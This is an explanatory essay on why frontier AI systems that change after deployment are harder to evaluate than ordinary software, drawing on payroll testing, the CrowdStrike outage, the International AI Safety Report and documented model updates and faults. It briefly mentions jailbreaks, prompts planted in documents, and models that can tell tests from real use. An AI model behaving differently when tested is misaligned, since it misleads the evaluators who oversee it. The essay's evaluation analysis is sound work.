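# Why frontier AI systems that keep changing are harder to evaluate than traditional software

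## How ordinary software and frontier AI systems are evaluated

A frontier AI system is a product that combines one of the most capable general-purpose AI models with the software and settings around it. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out office work. Before a hospital or bank relies on such a system, somebody usually evaluates it by running a planned test or study of what it can do, how it behaves or how safe it is. The developer then updates the system, either by changing it after deployment or by replacing its model with a newer one, but the evaluation still describes the version that was tested.

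Ordinary software also changes after testing, and engineers have spent decades developing ways to recheck it. Whether frontier AI is harder to evaluate depends on how well those methods apply to it.

### One tax rate, from the edit to the new version

Engineers check conventional software against a specification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the software in medical devices, defines a specification in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) as "a document that states requirements", usually with criteria for checking whether the product meets them.

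Payroll programs have an unusually good specification. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, tells developers how to calculate the tax that employers deduct from wages under Pay As You Earn (PAYE). HMRC's *Specification for PAYE Tax Table Routines* (2026) has more than fifty pages of formulas, rounding rules and rate tables, and opens with a list of recent versions, their dates and what changed in each.

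On 6 April 2023 the fourth Scottish tax rate rose from 41% to 42%. (Two other Scottish figures changed the same day, both for the highest earners.) For somebody in that band, the tax for a full year comes from one line of arithmetic:

tax = £6,376.52 + rate × (taxable pay − £31,092)

The first figure is the tax due on the three lower bands, and £31,092 is where the fourth band starts. On taxable pay of £40,000, the old rate gives £10,028.80 and the new one gives £10,117.88. A tester can calculate £10,117.88 before anyone runs the program, and if the program prints something else, it is wrong. HMRC allows software that follows the formulas to differ from the paper tax tables by a penny, or exceptionally by two.

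The edit changes one number, but the program uses that number in several places, which a programmer can find by reading the code. The rate appears in the formula for the fourth band. It also determines a stored total, the tax due on the first four bands together, which the program needs for everyone who earns more. And under one tax code, SD1, the employer taxes the whole of a payment at the fourth rate. If the programmer changes the rate but forgets the stored total, the program still gives the right answer for the employee on £40,000. People above the band pay £940.48 a year too little (1% of the band's width, which was £94,048 that year), and tests that include no high earner will not catch the mistake.

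So after the edit, the tests need new expected answers in the fourth band, above it, and under code SD1. They also need cases a pound either side of £31,092, because programs often go wrong where they switch from one rule to another. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) likewise recommend testing a program that changes method at 100 items with 99, 100 and 101 items. Their minimum standard, written for the US standards agency NIST, also includes automatic scans of the code, tests that together run at least 80% of its statements, and tests that caught earlier bugs.

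The program should give English and Welsh employees, and Scots on lower pay, exactly the same answers as before. Regression testing checks that it does. A regression is something that worked before an update and works worse after it. The simplest policy is to rerun every old test, the "retest all" approach in *Regression Testing*, a software engineering text. NASA recommends a more selective method, which is to record which tests check which requirement, then run all the tests for any requirement the change affects. Very minor edits usually need fewer tests, unless they are in a critical part of the program.

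After any change to medical device software, even a small one, the FDA requires the developer to reassess whether the software is valid and analyse the change's effect on the whole system. The agency has good reason to be strict. It traced 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and in 192 of those 242 cases, the manufacturer had introduced the defect in a change made after the product first shipped.

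The payroll calendar leaves time for all this. For the tax year that began on 6 April 2026, HMRC confirmed most of the new values by early December 2025, in a letter that PAYadvice.UK published as *HMRC confirm most of the 2026/2027 values for software* (2025). HMRC released test data on 19 January, with *Software developers* (2026), and version 24.0 of the specification in February. In its *February 2026 issue of the Employer Bulletin* (2026), HMRC told small employers who use its free payroll program to run version 26.0 from 6 April. Commercial developers who have finished their own testing can apply for official recognition of their product under HMRC's *Real Time Information internet submissions 2025 to 2026 technical specifications* (2024).

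### A product that nobody wrote line by line

Developers train a language model instead of programming its answers. In the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text. The training process compares the prediction with what really came next and adjusts the model's weights to make the next prediction a little better. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. In 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. It put the number of weights in the trillions for some models and described most of the inner workings as inscrutable, even to the developers. An engineer can open the file of weights, but no entry in it corresponds to the fourth Scottish rate.

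A user steers the model with a prompt, which is the text given to it, and the company that built the product usually adds standing instructions of its own. Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the results. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) asked models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. With one of the models, moving the same instruction from before the text to after it raised accuracy from 63.8% to 79.3% on discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers, but cut accuracy from 68.8% to 51.8% on general internet comments. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are out of date, but a test result still applies to a specific combination of model and prompt.

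The model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. The software around it then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 and "non-toxic" 0.3, about three in ten attempts will answer "non-toxic" and contradict the rest. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely piece, though Ma and colleagues note that outputs can vary even then.

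The larger gap is in the specification. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) discusses a product that summarises a conversation between a patient and a clinician. Such a product might add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, a clear failure that a tester can look for. But thousands of different summaries of the same conversation would be acceptable, and nobody can list them all or say exactly when omissions make a summary bad. Developers write rules for how their models should behave, but the rules cover only a fraction of what people ask, and many require judgement to apply.

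### Benchmarks, red-teaming and monitoring

Evaluators work around the missing specification in three main ways. The first is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When the correct answers are known, a benchmark resembles the payroll tests, except that the result is a percentage and nobody expects a perfect score. Otherwise, people or other models grade the output against written criteria, and their mistakes affect the score.

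Percentages need care. The general comments that Ma and colleagues used numbered 1,000, of which 41 were toxic. A program that answered "non-toxic" every time would have scored 95.9%, which beats every combination of model and prompt they tried. (They also computed F1, a measure that penalises this trick.)

Benchmarks can serve as regression tests, but testers can't treat every wrong answer as a bug, the way they would with payroll software. Ma and colleagues compared five models in ten pairs, treating each pair as a possible update. Two of the five had been served in succession under the same public model name. Across the pairs, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer nearly always became wrong. Ma and colleagues propose testing groups of similar cases, such as toxic comments about politics, and counting a test as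 failed only when the group's score moves past a threshold. That seems sensible, but two competent testers could choose different groups and thresholds.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke failures. They might disguise a dangerous request as fiction, or plant hostile instructions in a document that the system will read. Red-teaming closely resembles penetration testing in computer security, where assessors try to defeat a system's protections as an attacker would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows much less, since the next attacker may be cleverer or have more time.

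Monitoring means watching the system in use, through logs, complaints and automatic alarms, to catch failures that the first two methods miss. DSIT calls testing a model on chosen inputs "spot checks", which are useful but give no quantitative guarantee of safety. The FDA considers it unreasonable to evaluate every input that a generative model might receive, and suggests supplementing the review before sale with monitoring afterwards. However, monitoring finds some failures only after they have reached a user.

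### Who does the checking

The developer has the most information about a model, including the weights, the training data, its own test results and usage records, and it can examine the model months before release. But it also wants to sell the product. The FDA warned in 2002 that validating one's own software is extremely difficult, and advised an independent evaluation where possible, especially for higher-risk uses.

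An outside evaluator, such as a research group, an auditing firm or a government institute, is independent of the developer but sees only what the developer allows. Developers sometimes share internal documents or a version of the system without the usual safeguards, but often the evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies. According to DSIT, companies in 2024 frequently withheld the direct access to models and the information about data and methods that a rigorous audit needs.

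A customer sees its own prompts, the replies, and the developer's published documents, but it cannot see inside the model. Its advantage over everyone else is that it knows what the system is for and can build tests from its own past cases. The FDA expects medical device makers to struggle to learn the architecture, training method or data of a model they buy. It compares them to manufacturers that put off-the-shelf software in a device, which give up control of the software's life cycle but remain responsible for safety.

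Within its legal powers, the regulator can demand documents that a customer cannot. For payroll software, HMRC also has the correct answers to check results against. A medical regulator assessing a device built on another company's model has no such answers, and the manufacturer may be unable to supply the details it requests because the model's developer never shared them.

### Where ordinary software has the same trouble

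Some conventional software is less tidy than payroll. One example is the Falcon sensor, which runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. On 19 July 2024 its maker, the security company CrowdStrike, sent out an update that caused a "widespread outage" (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition of one detection feature listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the tests, including a fixed set of 12 automated cases, and the first live updates all had a wildcard in the last field, meaning "match anything", so the sensor never read that field. The July update required a real comparison in field 21, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash the computer. A separate checking program had passed the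 update because it was also built to expect 21 inputs, and the company did not release the update in stages.

Certification did not prevent the outage either. CrowdStrike puts each new release of the Windows sensor through a Microsoft testing programme with the content files current at the time, then keeps sending new content files to the certified sensor. The company classes these files as configuration data, not code, and Black and colleagues' minimum standard does not cover configuration files either. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has added staged releases and release notes, and has given customers more control over when the files arrive.

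Several complaints about frontier AI also apply to software in general, and the difference is one of degree. Nobody can test every input to a program unless it is tiny. Small edits can break distant parts of a conventional system. Online services change continuously, few customers ever see the source code, and an approved product can gradually come to differ from the version the approver examined. I would add randomness to this list, although it is usually left off. Conventional programs that run several processes at once also fail unpredictably, and testers can handle the random sampling in AI outputs by repeating each test and counting the results.

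Evaluating frontier AI systems seems to differ in kind from evaluating ordinary software in two ways. The first is that no specification defines a correct answer for much of what people ask of an AI system. Everybody agrees that a computer has failed when it crashes, and a payslip can be checked against HMRC's formulas. But evaluators can disagree about whether an update made an AI system worse, even when they are looking at the same outputs.

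The second is that nobody can yet understand a trained model well enough to trace a change to its effects. Eighteen days after the outage, CrowdStrike could name the missing input, add a check for it, and state that this failure could not recur. A developer whose model misbehaves can retrain it and show that the failure has become rarer on the prompts it tried, but it cannot identify a specific fault as CrowdStrike did with field 21. This limit applies only to the model. The ordinary code around it, which stores files or passes requests along, can be checked with ordinary methods.

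A system can also show one of the two differences without the other. If a language model worked out payslips, a tester could run HMRC's official test data through it, as with any payroll program, and check the answers against the specification. But a programmer who has read the formula in a conventional program knows what it will do with an untested salary. With the model, the tester would have to try that salary too, and try it again after the next update.

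## What the International AI Safety Report said in 2024 and what later editions added

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The attending countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI to give governments a shared account of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the project. Seventy-five experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated its advisory panel. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the interim version in May 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, but the writers controlled the content and recommended no policies.

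The writers had about six months to produce the report. Bengio left companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest, although the report cites plenty of company research. Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative".

The interim report is a survey, and readers have to assemble an argument about systems that change after testing from several chapters, starting with chapter 3, on how researchers assess AI.

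### Testing and prediction in the 2024 report

DSIT opens that chapter by saying that plans to govern AI assume developers and policymakers can measure what a system can do and what effects it may have. Much of the rest of the chapter gives reasons to doubt this. Scientists understand these models about as well as they understand brains or cells. Their methods for looking inside the models often give conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, and some fail basic sanity checks.

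Evaluators infer a system's capabilities from how it responds to particular inputs, so they can overestimate or underestimate what it can do. Some models have scored well on a benchmark because their developers had accidentally trained them on the answers. Others can do more than their first results suggest, because nobody has yet found the best way to use them. OpenAI's GPT-4 at first scored 42.5% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems. Later researchers who built on GPT-4 reached 84.3%. Those scores are old now, but they show how an assessment can become outdated as people get better at using a model, even when the underlying model stays the same.

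Some comparisons with people also rest on little evidence. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, came from a single graduate student.

Developers' red teams seem to have missed many jailbreaks of modern chatbots (prompts that get round a model's safety rules). Ordinary users found such jailbreaks before researchers began to study them. DSIT also points out that a red team can show that a model can produce a harmful output, but not how often it will do so in real use or how much harm would follow.

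Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average performance will rise as they add training data and computing power, but specific abilities are less predictable. For example, models above a certain size became accurate at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. Some researchers suspect that such jumps partly reflect the scoring, because steady improvement can look like a sudden leap if a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If they are right, evaluators could get earlier warning of new abilities by choosing better measures.

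The experts also disagreed about whether AI progress would be slow or extremely rapid. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and training data about two and a half times. Optimists thought that further increases in both would keep improving AI. Sceptics thought that AI still lacked abilities such as causal reasoning and would need conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing is hard to predict.

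### The argument in four premises

Put together, the argument about changing systems runs as follows:

1. Developers change the capabilities of frontier AI systems often. The 2024 report states this, though only briefly where it concerns updates to deployed products.
2. Assessment is slow and partial. The report states this as well. It has a great deal on "partial", but on "slow" it mainly notes that evaluation can take significant effort, time, resources and expertise.
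3. Results for one version do not settle how the next will behave. This is an inference.
4. Institutions rely on the systems anyway. The report states part of this, as a warning about dependence.

A further inference is that institutions rely on systems whose future behaviour is uncertain, and that their evidence may be about versions they no longer run.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the 2024 report comes close to stating in two places. The executive summary says that tests can mislead because systems may behave differently "with additional adjustments to their components". A later passage on models that anyone can download and modify says that if one version has a flaw, customised versions may not share it. The report presents this as an advantage, but by the same reasoning, good test results for one version may not hold for another.

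Test results carry over to an updated system to varying degrees, which the premise as worded doesn't reflect. An update to a chatbot's menu probably leaves an old safety test almost as informative as before, whereas a new model may make it nearly worthless. The argument works only if evaluators can't easily tell which kind of update they are looking at. The 2024 report supports this indirectly by describing how little anyone understands about how models work internally.

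On the fourth premise, DSIT warns that if finance, healthcare and other critical sectors all depend on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. Several banks using the same model might also make similar decisions and destabilise a market. These are good reasons to worry about dependence, but they have little to do with outdated test results, because a bank could retest after every update and still fail alongside its competitors.

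The interim report argues from the pace of AI progress much more than from updates to deployed products. It has long sections on computing power, data and forecasts, but only a short paragraph on updates, which it presents largely as repairs. Developers add capabilities and fix flaws as people discover them, in what the report calls a "cat-and-mouse" game. Much later, the report warns that each new version quickly reaches a large number of users, and so does any new flaw. Its statement that a regulatory fix may be outdated by the time it arrives refers to a fast-moving market, not to a product that changed after a regulator approved it.

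Evidence of rapid progress does not establish that deployed systems are unstable. A developer could release a far better model every year and still keep the old one available, unchanged. A small update could also break a hospital's summarising tool in a year with hardly any progress. Showing that systems change faster than they can be assessed would require knowing how often developers update them and how long an adequate evaluation takes. The chapters on capabilities and assessment give no figure for either.

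### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. It called the policymakers' side of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to weigh risks before much evidence exists. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

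Companies and governments were already trying to ease the dilemma. Some schemes add specific protections when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to show evidence of safety before they release a new model. Requiring evidence before release would address the third premise for new models, but it would do less about a series of updates to an existing model unless the rules specified when an updated model counts as new.

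The 2025 edition also described an "evaluation gap" for safety, meaning that a model can pass current risk evaluations and still be unsafe. Bengio gives the example of OpenAI's o1. Users found ways around its safety training within days of its release, and researchers publicised a reliable method three weeks after it. This edition covered updates slightly more than the interim one did. Its list of general technical challenges includes the risk that a model update, like a first release, can suddenly expose many users to a flaw.

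The report was finished on 5 December 2024 and was out of date before it was published the following month. In between, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The results included a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. With no time to redo the analysis, he added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. No public information was available yet about how o3 performed in real use.

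### Publishing between editions

In October and November 2025 Bengio's team published two shorter "key updates". The first covered AI capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. The team published them because it thought a yearly report could not keep up with AI, which could change in important ways within months or even weeks.

More frequent publication shortens the delay, but each report still describes a particular moment. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. It describes existing reviews of AI capabilities, including its own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". It listed solving mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things AI could not yet do, but AI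 systems have since solved such problems.

This edition also widened the term "evaluation gap" to cover any difference between what tests show and how a system performs, or what risk it poses, once people use it. Test results can make a system look more useful than it is in practice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Tests may also miss dangerous capabilities, making a system look safer than it is, because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

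An evaluation gap exists even if the developer never changes the system. Suppose a bank tests an AI system on 500 old customer complaints before using it. New complaints may differ from the old ones, so the test may be a poor guide from the first day. If the developer then replaces the model, the bank's results also come from a different system than the one it now uses. Rerunning the test on the new model fixes that problem, but the 500 old complaints may still differ from the ones the bank now receives.

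The 2026 edition gives another example of the evidence dilemma. During 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Although the developers had no proof of this danger, they released the models with additional safeguards. They risked adding some safeguards that were unnecessary, and they also risked releasing models whose safeguards might not hold.

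The new edition strengthens the case for the first premise. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training, and from letting models use more computing power as they answer. Initial training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later training generally needs less computing power, and a developer can give a finished model more time to answer without retraining it. So developers can probably make significant changes more often than they could when most progress depended on building a bigger model.

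The third premise gets less support. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring and updates as the last of six stages in developing AI systems. At this stage, developers collect feedback, fix problems that appear in use, train the model further, and connect it to databases of recent facts. They write that this lets a model gain capabilities over successive rounds of training "while maintaining stability". If updates usually are that stable, old test results should remain a fair guide to the new version, and the argument is much weaker.

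## What can change in a deployed AI system

An update need not touch the model at all, because much of what a supplier can change lies in the software around it.

At the bank that tested an AI system on 500 old complaints, an employee now gives the system a new complaint about a disputed card payment and asks for a draft reply that follows the bank's refund policy. The bank's software sends the request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The request passes through several parts that the supplier or the bank can change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it, and notes that current rules mostly address the model.

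### One request from start to finish

A router chooses the model and server that handle each request. Changing the router can give some users a different model while everything else stays the same. For example, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows users a notice when its apps switch models after blocking a request, and labels the answer with the model that produced it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when OpenAI rerouted some requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a security measure, only a test version of one program showed a notice at first.

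The system then adds its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. A bank that uses the API can write its own, but in a ready-made chatbot the supplier writes them, and a new line can affect every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other. Outsiders usually can't read a system prompt, so they have to infer any changes from the system's answers.

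Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and a new filter can block requests that worked the day before. After somebody reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter without changing the model's name. The company's filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so a document attached to the complaint could trigger a block even if the employee typed nothing unusual. The bank's programmers might miss the block because the API returns a refusal from one of these filters as a normal response, with a field that marks it as a refusal. Software that checks only for errors would pass the refusal along as if it were a draft.

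The system finds the refund policy using search software, which picks out passages and adds them to the prompt. If the bank rewrites the policy, the drafts should change, and the staff who rewrote it will know why. A change to the search software is harder to spot, because a draft may still read well when the search has missed an exception to the policy. Some suppliers now run the search too. Since November 2026, customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek have been able to let its API search the web, read files and assemble the results for the model, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). Web pages also change without the bank or the supplier doing anything.

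The model may also use tools, such as one that looks up the disputed payment. The harness, the code around the model that gives it instructions, controls which tools it can use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files with a tool that rejects badly formed edits. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes reports of the model deleting and rewriting a file after a failed edit, which can go wrong if interrupted halfway. The Codex harness also replaces long conversations with summaries, and in OpenAI's tests, performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. A programmer is probably less likely to notice a detail missing from a summary than a missing file.

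The model itself can also change, because further training alters its weights and can affect any of its behaviour. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced its V4-Flash model with one of the same size and design that had gone through the later stages of training again. DeepSeek reported scores far above those of its V4-Pro preview, and customers got the new version without changing their code. Sometimes the supplier is the first to notice a problem. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of answers, but its automatic monitoring showed a rise in content flags.

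A supplier can save memory by storing a model's weights as less precise numbers, which is called quantization. A weight of 0.73614 might become 0.74. Each rounding error is tiny, but a large model has billions of weights, and together the errors can change which piece of text is most likely when two are close. Few customers would notice, because the model's name stays the same and most answers look about the same.

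The time a model spends reasoning before it answers can also change. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws based on the computing power used in training could miss gains from longer reasoning. A supplier can also reduce reasoning time. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster answers, and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. It restored Extended 25 days later. Users could see that answers came faster, but probably only those with hard problems had much chance of noticing that the answers were worse.

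### Snapshots and aliases

The bank's software has to specify which model to use. It can name a snapshot, which is a fixed version with its own identifier, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. It can also name an alias, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which the supplier can later point to a newer snapshot.

Suppliers openly state that the model behind an alias can change. Google Cloud automatically moves its Gemini aliases to each new stable version. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, and recommended specific versions for products in real use. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has five entries between May and October 2026 for the alias chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT. In most of them, OpenAI warns that it will update the alias regularly.

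Model names can be confusing. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the 4.6 generation, a Claude name without a date has referred to a fixed snapshot, whereas for some earlier models the undated name is an alias. So claude-sonnet-4-5 can later refer to a different snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same one. Abraham and Bucknall mistakenly list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage, though they describe the new names correctly elsewhere.

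The name deepseek-chat is the clearest example of a name that stays the same while the model behind it changes. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under it in nineteen months, and DeepSeek added an eleventh in April 2026, when it also announced that it would discontinue the name.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
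| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 91 (planned end) |

DeepSeek replaced V3.1-Terminus after a week, before a customer who needed two weeks to test it could have finished. DeepSeek announced each of its updates, so they were not silent updates, which are changes that materially affect behaviour and that the supplier does not disclose. The announcements mostly described improvements, such as V3-0324 raising the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. Customers had to run their own tests to find out what had got worse.

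A model name that includes a version number can still refer to different models over time. DeepSeek launched deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026, changed the model behind it in July, and in September began sending requests for that name to V4.1-Flash, a model with a new architecture. Some names also have no snapshot that customers can request. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of GPT-5's fast chat model so that published research results would not change.

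### The same model from different hosts

Many customers reach a model through a host, a company that runs other developers' models on its own computers. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's own API does not have them. If the bank's complaint quoted a violent threat, the same model might draft a reply through OpenAI's API but be blocked on Azure. A bank that had tested the model through OpenAI would not have expected the block.

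Hosts can also choose the numerical precision at which they run a model. OpenAI lets anyone download the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. Together AI states that it runs them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose its precision. The two hosts may well use the same precision, but customers can't tell from the documentation. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published its precision.

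Whether a model name stays with one version or moves to a newer one can even depend on the host. When DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October 2026, it moved its deepseek-flash name to the new version. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists the original and the update under separate names, so customers there can choose between them.

### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how faults in the software that runs Claude made some answers worse for several weeks.

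On 5 August a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming feature, which would let the model handle up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers, and the error began affecting more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same place. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on its own platforms on 16 September.

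On 25 August, an incorrect settings change made servers with Google's TPU chips give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault went back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), they replaced it with a proper fix. This exposed another bug that the workaround had been hiding, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the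 next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the problem on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups first, but the evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from looking at many of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

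A customer would have had little chance of finding the routing error in its first weeks. If the bank had rerun its 500 complaints in mid-August, about four would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of the drafts from those servers might have been fine.

All three faults were in ordinary code, and engineers could reverse them once they had identified them, much as CrowdStrike did after its outage. Unlike CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed computers, Anthropic's mostly made answers somewhat worse, and it took weeks to distinguish this from normal variation. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

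The effects also varied by host. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside hosts. Around that time, Anthropic told customers that snapshots with the same date were "identical across all platforms and do not change". That may have been true of the models, but the quality of answers differed between platforms.

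### Similar accounts since then

In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
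- On 26 March it changed the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

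The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic missed all three problems because its staff were using different builds of the program from the public one. Anthropic's promise to have more employees use the exact public build is consistent with that explanation, but the company also found that two unrelated experiments had made the deletion bug hard to reproduce.

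OpenAI has also reported faults. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models on image tasks before the fix measured worse performance than the models now deliver under the same names.

Many changes of this kind do no harm. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers without changing its weights. User complaints also don't always have a single cause. When Tibo and the Codex team investigated reports of declining quality in October 2025, they found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, and two months of prompt changes had not made Codex worse. They did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence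 in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

### What a fixed snapshot holds constant

Customers can avoid some of these changes by naming a snapshot and using it until the supplier retires it. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing identifier, and releases any new version under a new one. This solves the deepseek-chat problem, in which a supplier replaces a model with its successor under the same name. That is probably a bigger problem than a fault in a small share of requests, because replacing a model can change far more.

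A customer that also builds its own product around the snapshot avoids many of the other changes, because it writes the system prompt, chooses the documents and tools, and can often set the reasoning effort itself. The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 did not affect the API, so a bank that called the API from its own harness would have seen no difference.

The supplier still controls the systems that run the model. Anthropic lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among what can change under a fixed identifier. It describes the resulting differences as minor and occasional. But the August 2025 faults were in routing and token generation, so a fixed identifier would not have protected customers from them. Chauvin and colleagues add that API providers in general may change their chips or inference software, and might quietly switch to a less precise copy of the weights.

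A model snapshot can give varying answers even when nobody has changed anything. Servers process requests from several customers in one batch, and the other requests in the batch can slightly alter the probabilities the model computes. Even if the bank sets the temperature to zero, it therefore can't treat every difference between two runs as a sign of an update.

The bank would not want the supplier to freeze everything either. If the filters stayed as they were on the day of the evaluation, a jailbreak published the following week would keep working for as long as the supplier sold the snapshot.

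## Why an update can alter behaviour nobody meant to change

When a supplier edits a router or a system prompt, its engineers can at least see which lines they changed. Further training changes the model's weights, and nobody can list all the behaviours that will change as a result.

### One set of weights for everything

The programmer who raised the fourth Scottish tax rate could search the code for every place that used that rate. A language model uses largely the same weights for tax, poetry and medical questions, rather than a separate section for each.

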